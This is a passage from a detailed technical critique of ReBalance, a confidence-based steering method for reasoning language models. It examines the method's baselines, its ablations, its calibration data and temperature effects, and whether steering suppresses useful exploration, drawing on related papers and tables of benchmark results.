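For its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek evaluated these models with a limit of 32,768 tokens, twice that used for ReBalance. On GPQA, it reported 33.8 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 49.1 for the 7-billion one, far above ReBalance's 21.7 and 39.4. On MATH-500, it reported 83.9 and 92.8 per cent, slightly above ReBalance's 83.0 and 92.6. Prompts and sampling settings also differed, but on these two benchmarks the unmodified models did at least as well with the longer limit as the steered models did with the shorter one.

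Li and colleagues did not test ReBalance with a longer token limit, but they did test one with FlashThink, a rival method that uses a second language model to decide when to stop. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens increased QwQ-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 56.7 to 66.7 per cent and left its MATH-500 score almost unchanged.

Unfinished chains cannot explain all of the gains in accuracy. On StrategyQA, the smallest model's unsteered responses averaged 435 tokens, so at most 2.7 per cent of them can have reached the 16,000-token limit, yet accuracy rose by 4.5 points with steering. A gain in accuracy under a fixed limit is useful to anyone who has to work with one, but it isn't evidence that the model stopped overthinking or underthinking.

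### Baselines that move

The unsteered models' scores differ from one part of the paper to another. An appendix that compares ReBalance with a simpler method gives these figures:

| Model and benchmark | Main results | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B, AMC 2023 | 62.5 → 72.5% | 55.0 → 80.0% |
| Distilled 7B, AMC 2023 | 85.0 → 92.5% | 75.0 → 95.0% |
| Distilled 7B, AIME 2024 | 46.7 → 53.3% | 40.0 → 56.7% |
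| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 53.3 → 63.3% | 46.7 → 63.3% |

The gain is larger in the appendix in all four cases. A difference of two problems on AIME could easily be chance, but the 7-billion-parameter model's baseline on AMC differs by four problems out of 40. Averaging that baseline over 16 samples per problem gave 74.8 per cent, in line with the appendix, so the main results may come from different settings or unusually lucky baseline runs. The main results also list the same average length, 11,923 tokens, for that model on both AIME contests, which looks like a copying error.

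The figures for rival methods also vary. FlashThink's score with QwQ-32B on AIME 2025 is 40.0 per cent in the main results and 60.0 per cent in the appendix, apparently with the same limit. The size of ReBalance's effect on the small contests is very uncertain, though none of this suggests that it has no effect.

### Fixed weights and single inputs

Li and colleagues tested a simpler method, which uses the same vector with a constant weight. On MATH-500, they tried weights from −3 to +3 with the 7-billion-parameter model and QwQ-32B. Positive weights raised accuracy but lengthened the chains, by 147 per cent for QwQ-32B at +3. Negative weights shortened the chains and lowered accuracy. The vector therefore controls how much the model explores, and varying its weight gave a better combination of accuracy and length than any constant weight.

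They also tested each input alone with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, holding the other at its average. Each cell gives accuracy and mean tokens:

| Input | MATH-500 | GSM8K | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no steering) | 79.6%, 4,516 | 76.0%, 1,018 | 41.2%, 8,785 |
| Confidence and variance | 83.0%, 3,474 | 78.3%, 765 | 43.9%, 7,235 |
| Confidence only | 82.6%, 3,387 | 78.1%, 890 | 41.7%, 6,612 |
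| Variance only | 76.6%, 3,596 | 78.0%, 658 | 39.6%, 6,876 |

With confidence alone, ReBalance did nearly as well on MATH-500 as the full method and used slightly fewer tokens. Adding the variance helped most on OlympiadBench, but the gain of 2.2 points, about 15 problems, is within the noise of single runs. The variance seems to be a refinement, even though it is central to the method's explanation of overthinking.

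The version that uses variance alone may do poorly because it can never push the model to explore. It holds confidence at its average, which is almost certainly below the threshold of 0.939, so the sign of the weight stays fixed at −1.

GPQA scores varied with the shape of the gates for no obvious reason. The researchers compared five shapes, from a smooth curve to an abrupt step. The smallest model scored between 17.2 and 21.7 per cent, and the 7-billion-parameter model between 38.9 and 43.0. These ranges are nearly as wide as ReBalance's reported gains on GPQA of 4.6 and 5.6 points. The default gate ranked first for the smaller model and fourth for the larger one. On MATH-500, all five shapes beat the unsteered model for both sizes.

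### Vectors from other datasets

The choice of calibration problems matters mainly through the threshold. Li and colleagues repeated the preparation with eight other datasets and tested each version on MATH-500 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. These are some of the results:

| Calibration data | Threshold τ | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.944 | 80.6% | 3,221 |
| MATH | 0.939 | 83.0% | 3,474 |
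| AIME 2025 | 0.902 | 84.0% | 3,796 |
| StrategyQA | 0.858 | 83.4% | 3,667 |
| GPQA | 0.828 | 81.4% | 4,260 |

With a lower threshold, the controller pushes towards exploration after more steps. After a step with confidence 0.90, for example, the version calibrated on MATH pushes towards commitment, while the one calibrated on GPQA pushes towards exploration. Chains should therefore get longer as the threshold falls, and across all nine datasets the rank correlation between threshold and length is −0.97. This is good evidence that the controller works as designed, although the vectors also differ between datasets.

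Accuracy does not follow this order. The researchers conclude that harder calibration problems give better accuracy and easier ones give shorter chains, and they recommend problems of medium difficulty. GPQA does not fit the claim about accuracy, because calibrating on this hard set gave one of the lowest accuracies, along with the longest chains.

### The temperature test

To see whether the controller copes with other levels of confidence, Li and colleagues kept it fixed and changed the temperature. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave these results on MATH-500:

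| Temperature | Confidence, lower and upper quartile | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00, 1.00 | 68.4 → 77.0% | 31% |
| 0.4 | 0.96, 1.00 | 72.6 → 79.6% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 0.85, 1.00 | 79.4 → 81.6% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.72, 0.98 | 81.0 → 84.6% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 0.55, 0.94 | 82.4 → 82.4% | 25% |

Confidence rises as the temperature falls because the software evidently reads the probabilities after temperature has rescaled them. It also appears to read them after a filter that keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 95 per cent. If one token reaches 95 per cent alone, the filter discards the rest and that token's probability becomes exactly 1.

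At a temperature of 0.2, at least three quarters of the steps had a confidence of 1.00, so steering usually pushed the model towards exploration. Yet the chains became almost a third shorter. Li and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to reduced underthinking. A more specific explanation is that steering breaks endless loops, which would shorten the chains and raise accuracy. Escaping loops probably also accounts for part of DEER's and SEAL's gains with this model.

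At a temperature of 1.0, ReBalance used a quarter fewer tokens but did not improve accuracy. The unsteered model scored 82.4 per cent at that temperature, three problems short of the 83.0 per cent that ReBalance reached in the main experiment. For this model on MATH-500, raising the temperature alone therefore achieves most of the accuracy gain but none of the token savings.

### Changing the temperature instead

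Li and colleagues also built a variant without a steering vector, which sets the temperature to 1.2 when the same confidence signals indicate underthinking and to 0.7 when they indicate overthinking. They tested it with three models on AMC, OlympiadBench and two years of AIME. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and test, accuracy was about 50 per cent without intervention, 57 with the changing temperature and 61 with steering. The variant used 14 per cent fewer tokens than no intervention, and steering used 27 per cent fewer.

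About two thirds of the accuracy gain thus came without changing the hidden states. The default temperature was already 0.7, so the variant seems to differ from the baseline only in its extra randomness after confident steps. Both this result and the damage from setting Bᵤ to zero suggest that some exploration at confident points helps.

But there may be another explanation, because in the temperature test more randomness helped the smallest model even without a confidence signal. Running the same twelve combinations at a constant temperature of about 1.0 would show whether the timing matters.

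### What the vector represents

Li and colleagues also tried steering with their other vector, the one built from steps before and after the first correct answer. They fitted the control function in the same way and tested both vectors with the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Vector | MATH-500 | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 4,516 | 23.3% | 12,596 |
| Before and after the correct answer | 81.8% | 4,715 | 20.0% | 12,563 |
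| Low and high confidence | 83.0% | 3,474 | 36.7% | 9,040 |

The vector based on the answer saved almost no tokens. Li and colleagues take this as support for their confidence-based tags. It could equally mean that the successful vector represents something other than overthinking and underthinking, such as the difference between starting a step with "Wait" and starting it with an equation. In that case, ReBalance would be close to SEAL with a variable strength, and its advantage would come from when it intervenes.

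The comparison isn't quite fair to the weaker vector either. The fitting procedure ties the amplitudes to the distance between the two group averages, which was more than five times as large for the confidence-based groups, so the moderate push from their vector was probably stronger by the same factor. Running both vectors at the same strength would show whether the direction or the strength made the difference.

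### DyCon, a later method from the same group

Yulin Li, Tengyao Tu and several of their co-authors later developed DyCon, which suppresses hesitation words when little work seems to remain. For the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, Tu and colleagues compare it with SEAL, NoWait, DEER and five other methods, but not with ReBalance. The two papers' results for that model allow only an indirect comparison:

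| Benchmark | ReBalance | Tokens saved | DyCon | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8 → 92.6% | 22% | 92.0 → 92.0% | 19% |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7 → 53.3% | 17% | 50.0 → 53.3% | 16% |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0 → 40.0% | 7% | 36.7 → 36.7% | 19% |
| GSM8K | 89.2 → 91.6% | 17% | 90.6 → 91.1% | 28% |
| AMC 2023 | 85.0 → 92.5% | 27% | 87.5 → 90.0% | 39% |

ReBalance raises the average score by 5.9 points and DyCon raises it by 1.3. Most of that difference comes from the baselines, because the unsteered model scored 3.2 points higher on average in the DyCon paper. The unsteered model's chains were also longer in that paper on four of the five benchmarks, which would be consistent with a higher token limit. With the interventions, ReBalance's average score is only 1.4 points higher than DyCon's, and DyCon saved more tokens on three of the five benchmarks.

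## Whether steering spares useful exploration

ReBalance pushes a model hardest towards commitment after steps with low confidence, but stepwise confidence can be equally low whether a step is idle or useful. For example, the model may be repeating a check on an answer it already has. It may also be comparing two routes through a proof, in which case the push could make it drop the route that works.

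### Forking tokens

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the case for protecting uncertain points. The researchers, from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, recorded the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About half had entropy below 0.01, so the model was almost certain what to write. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672 (in natural logarithms), close to the 0.693 of an even choice between two tokens. The researchers call this fifth "forking tokens" because the reasoning can branch there. Typical examples are "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", while word endings and parts of formulas usually have very low entropy.

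One experiment tested whether uncertainty at the forking tokens is useful by setting their temperature separately from that of the other tokens. Lowering the temperature at the forking tokens reduced AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forking tokens gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the output into nonsense. The experiment comes close to testing steering, because a lower temperature also makes the model's leading option more likely. However, the temperature change affects every fork, including trivial choices such as "So" or "Thus". Some of the loss may also come from the endless loops that low temperatures encourage.

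They then tested the role of these tokens in training. Reinforcement learning normally adjusts the probability of every token in a chain. Wang, Yu and colleagues kept these adjustments only for the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch and discarded the rest. They trained three Qwen3 base models, which had not yet learned to reason at length, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table compares this with ordinary training on all tokens:

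| Base model | Average on six benchmarks, all tokens | Average, forking tokens only | Change on AIME 2025 | Change in average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 53.7% | 54.2% | +0.8 points | +37% |
| 14 billion | 61.4% | 64.4% | +4.8 points | +61% |
| 32 billion | 66.6% | 70.7% | +11.0 points | +24% |

Discarding four fifths of the adjustments did not harm the smallest model and helped the two larger ones. When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model only on the other 80 per cent of tokens, its scores fell sharply. They suggest that larger models have more capacity to benefit from exploration, but the trend comes from only three model sizes in one family. A test on Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result, but both versions scored so low that the researchers call it less convincing.

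Training can hardly raise the probability of a token that is already at 0.999, so most of the discarded adjustments were small. That explains why discarding them does little damage, but not why it helps. The experiment also shows where a model learns, which doesn't establish whether a trained model needs every uncertain moment in a chain. The models trained on forking tokens wrote longer chains at all three sizes, and some of that extra length may be waste.

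### What later work adds

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) tested whether uncertain points are forks. For each problem in MATH-500, it took one chain and chose five points where entropy jumped sharply and five where the change in entropy was among the lowest. It then resampled the rest of the chain 16 times from each point. Continuations from the sharp jumps differed much more in their text and conclusions. This supports the idea of forks, but a different choice at a fork can make the conclusion better or worse.

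Other researchers treat the words that act as forks in the reasoning as signs of waste. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) likewise finds that a few transition words account for most of a chain's entropy, so it uses average entropy as a rough count of these words to detect overthinking.

On AIME problems, *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) found that the forks its method selects most often are variables, digits and operators such as "x", "=" and "5", rather than hesitation words. In its analysis of AIME 2024, 83 per cent of the forks came right after a key step of the solution or in the middle of one. Accuracy also depended heavily on which fork the method used. Some low-entropy tokens, meanwhile, are confident mistakes, according to *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026).

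ReBalance responds to confidence across a whole step, so one uncertain token may not be enough to make it discourage exploration. In an otherwise predictable step of fifty tokens, a single open choice can leave stepwise confidence at about 0.97. That is still above the threshold for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the controller slightly encourages exploration. It is more likely to suppress useful exploration in steps with many uncertain tokens. Such steps are probably common, because *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) finds that high-entropy tokens cluster in narrow stretches of a chain.

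ReBalance also intervenes in a sensitive place, the first token after a blank line. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) measured entropy in four models' incorrect reasoning chains on AIME problems and found it consistently high right after such breaks. The breaks make up only 2 to 3 per cent of positions, yet 18 to 35 per cent of the most uncertain positions lie within two tokens of one. If the 2 to 3 per cent counts only the breaks themselves, the contrast is smaller than it looks, because the five positions around each break would make up 10 to 15 per cent of the text. Some of the uncertainty must also be only about how to word the next paragraph.

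### Second looks that leave the answer unchanged

Exploration can be useful even when it doesn't change the answer. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions and rate their confidence in words, on a ten-level scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gives the correct answer, the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes, every time the researchers interrupt it. Its stated confidence rises when a supporting fact appears in its reasoning, falls when Pericles comes up as an alternative, and rises again when Pericles is ruled out. Li and colleagues' formal definition would count everything after the first step as overthinking, but the extra reasoning helps the user judge how far to trust the answer.

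Six reasoning models, each tested on six datasets, stated their confidence with better calibration than comparable models without long reasoning in 33 of 36 comparisons. To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit the distilled 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning chains on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA. One edit removed expressions of doubt such as "maybe". Another removed backtracking and alternatives, leaving only the parts that supported the final answer. The model then read the edited chain and gave its answer and confidence again.

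The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and AUROC here compares the stated confidence of right and wrong answers:

| Chain | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, NonambigQA | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without expressions of doubt | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 | 50.0% | 0.262 | 0.784 |
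| Without backtracking and alternatives | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.728 |

Removing backtracking and alternatives left accuracy almost unchanged but nearly quadrupled the calibration error on TriviaQA. The model also became worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. ReBalance's main tests measure only accuracy and length, so they would show shorter reasoning with little change in accuracy and would not detect either problem.

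However, the edit exaggerates the effect. GPT-4.1 had the final answer and kept only the evidence for it, so the tested model read a one-sided case and became more confident. A steered model would write its own shorter chain and might still mention a serious objection. The experiment also measured only one model's stated confidence on factual questions, so it does not show that steering would make token probabilities less reliable in mathematics. More reflection is not always better either, since adding "Wait" to make the models think longer did not reliably improve calibration.

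Removing doubt can lower accuracy too. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) cut the chains of nine models at several points, altered the text before the cut and sampled eight continuations. They used only problems that every model had solved. In one alteration, another model paraphrased the reasoning, keeping the content but making the style more assertive. About 8 per cent of sentences in the continuations then expressed doubt, compared with 15 per cent in ordinary chains. Seven of the nine models wrote chains 22 to 62 per cent shorter, while the other two wrote chains more than three times as long. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration, including false facts and random characters, although most models still usually reached the right answer. The paraphrase also made the style unfamiliar,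 which may account for some of the loss.

The same researchers also tried adding doubt on logic problems by inserting "Wait" after each alteration. This helped most when the alteration was the start of an unrelated chain of reasoning. The share of problems that a model solved in most of its eight attempts then rose by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on the position of the cut. After an incorrect reasoning step, the gain was less than 1 point, perhaps because the models already recovered from most such errors.

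### Reflection words under ReBalance

Li and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that ReBalance preserves useful reasoning, including the lengths of wrong answers on MATH. With rival methods, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers became mostly short, which Li and colleagues interpret as underthinking. With ReBalance, the lengths of wrong answers stayed about as varied as they were originally. But a model can also give a long wrong answer because it abandoned a good approach too soon, as in the ellipse example, so this evidence covers only underthinking in the sense of stopping early.

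They also counted the words and phrases on SEAL's lists for reflection (checking) and transition (changing approach). The average counts per response are:

| Model | Reflection, unsteered | ReBalance | NoWait | Transition, unsteered | ReBalance | NoWait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | 30.3 | 10.5 | 1.6 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Distilled 7B | 19.2 | 12.8 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0 | 13.2 | 2.1 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
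| QwQ-32B | 26.7 | 22.1 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 5.4 | 0.1 |

ReBalance clearly leaves more of these words in place than NoWait does. But NoWait bans many of the words on the lists, which itself lowers its counts, and a model can still check its work using different words.

The drop in transition words is more worrying for exploration. In every model, transition words fell by a larger proportion than reflection words. For QwQ-32B, reflection words fell by 17 per cent, in line with the 19 per cent cut in length, whereas transition words fell by 47 per cent. The steered model therefore checked its work about as often per token but changed approach much less often. The counts can't show whether most of the lost changes were pointless, as a good controller should ensure, or whether some would have led to a solution, which is the harm that critics of steering fear. The counts also miss points inside an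 equation where the reasoning branches.

Li and colleagues conclude that keeping reflection and transition words appears to be a key factor in accuracy, but their figures for Qwen3-14B do not fit this conclusion well. The NoThinking prompt reduced that model's reflection words to 10.4 and its transition words to 2.8, both below ReBalance's counts, without changing its accuracy.

### Success over twenty attempts

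In a more informative test, Li and colleagues gave four models 20 attempts at each problem from AMC 2023 and two years of AIME, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. This score, Pass@20, should fall if steering makes a model use the same approach every time, even if single attempts become more reliable. Steering did not change the score in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In the other, the smallest model solved one more problem on AIME 2025 with steering. Steering also shortened the reasoning chains by 13 to 35 per cent.

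They also averaged accuracy over 16 attempts for three of the models, which gives a much steadier estimate than the single runs in their main results:

| Model and test | Average accuracy over 16 attempts | At least one of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 19.6 → 35.6% | 63.3 → 63.3% |
| Distilled 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 15.4 → 27.5% | 43.3 → 46.7% |
| Distilled 7B, AIME 2024 | 41.3 → 57.9% | 76.7 → 76.7% |
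| Distilled 7B, AIME 2025 | 27.3 → 40.0% | 66.7 → 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 67.1 → 73.1% | 90.0 → 90.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 54.4 → 57.3% | 80.0 → 80.0% |

On this evidence, steering makes the models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, and does not noticeably reduce the range of problems they can solve. The two columns are not strictly comparable. The unsteered 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 14,589 tokens on AIME 2025 in the first test and 10,447 in the second, so the settings evidently differed. As in the single runs, part of the gain in average accuracy probably comes from more chains finishing before the token limit.

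Pass@20 can also miss a large drop in a model's success rate. A model that solves a problem in 30 per cent of its attempts has a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one success in 20. If steering halved the rate to 15 per cent, the chance would still be 96 per cent. On AMC, the three larger models already solved every problem, so only a severe loss could show up in the score. AIME leaves more room for change, and pass@20 is fairly sensitive when a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of its attempts. Halving that rate would reduce the chance of at least one success from 64 to 40 per cent. But each AIME has only 30 problems, and few of them fall into this range for any one model. The total can also stay the same if a model loses one problem and gains another.

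### Creative writing

Li and colleagues also tested whether steering makes models less inventive in general, using a creative-writing benchmark judged by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark has 17 measures, including an overall score, a ranking against other models and ratings for qualities such as dialogue, pacing and creativity. With ReBalance, 71 per cent of these measures stayed the same or improved for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 88 per cent for the 7-billion one, 100 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 65 per cent for QwQ-32B.

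A gain of 0.1 counts the same as a gain of 5 in these percentages. Qwen3-14B's overall score rose from 42.6 to 50.5, but the other three models' scores rose by only 0.1 to 0.5. The creativity rating rose by 0.1 for three models and fell by 0.2 for QwQ-32B. Without margins of error, most of these changes seem too small to distinguish from no change.

The test is good evidence that a vector fitted on mathematics does not make a model's prose worse. It provides little evidence about exploration in a proof, where most routes fail and the model has to recognise the one that works. A story has many acceptable continuations, so a model can commit to the first one and still write well.

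### Branching from the same step

A direct test would take reasoning chains from the unsteered model and find the steps that the quartile rule tags as overthinking. Researchers would cut each chain off after such a step, then have the model continue it, say, 16 times with ReBalance and 16 times without. Both sets of continuations would start from the same problem and the same earlier mistakes, so any difference in success rate would have to come from steering or chance. If steering shortened the continuations without lowering their success rate, the hesitation was probably unnecessary. If steering lowered the success rate, especially where the model had no answer yet, it was cutting off useful exploration.

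The test would need many branches, because with success rates around one half, the difference at a single branch would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points. It would also need a generous token limit, so that steered chains don't score higher merely because more of them finish. Repeating the test at steps of ordinary confidence would show whether low confidence identifies the right moments to intervene.

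Cheng and colleagues came closest to this design. They took points where a model had just proposed an answer and sampled four continuations from each, with and without their confidence vector. After proposals in the middle of a chain, steering towards confidence shortened the rest of the chain by 1,323 tokens on average and removed about four further proposals, with little loss of accuracy. However, they chose each model's steering strength to keep accuracy nearly constant. The branch points also favour steering, since a model that has just proposed an answer rarely changes it later. Exploration matters most at uncertain steps before the first proposal.

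In their other experiment, Cheng and colleagues covered those early steps by applying weak steering from the first token. Chains became 8 to 20 per cent shorter, and average accuracy over five benchmarks fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. Olmo 3 32B had one of the largest losses on AIME 2026, where its accuracy fell from 80.8 to 75.8 per cent. They suggest that added confidence does the most harm early on, at pivotal steps where backtracking is useful.

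To test this, they let the models write 5,000 tokens before steering began. Olmo's score recovered to 79.2 per cent, and its average loss over the five benchmarks shrank from 2.3 to 0.7 points. But the distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 58.3 per cent on AIME with delayed steering, compared with 60.8 with immediate steering and 63.3 with none. The AIME scores are consistent with 120 attempts each, so Olmo's 5-point drop amounts to six attempts and could be chance. The delay also reduces the total amount of steering, and chains shorter than 5,000 tokens get none. Steering only the first 5,000 tokens would separate the effect of timing from that of amount.

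These results are for a vector that always steers towards confidence. ReBalance varies the strength of its steering and sometimes reverses the direction, which might avoid the early losses, but Cheng and colleagues did not test its controller. Their branching method would need little change to test it, branching at low-confidence steps.
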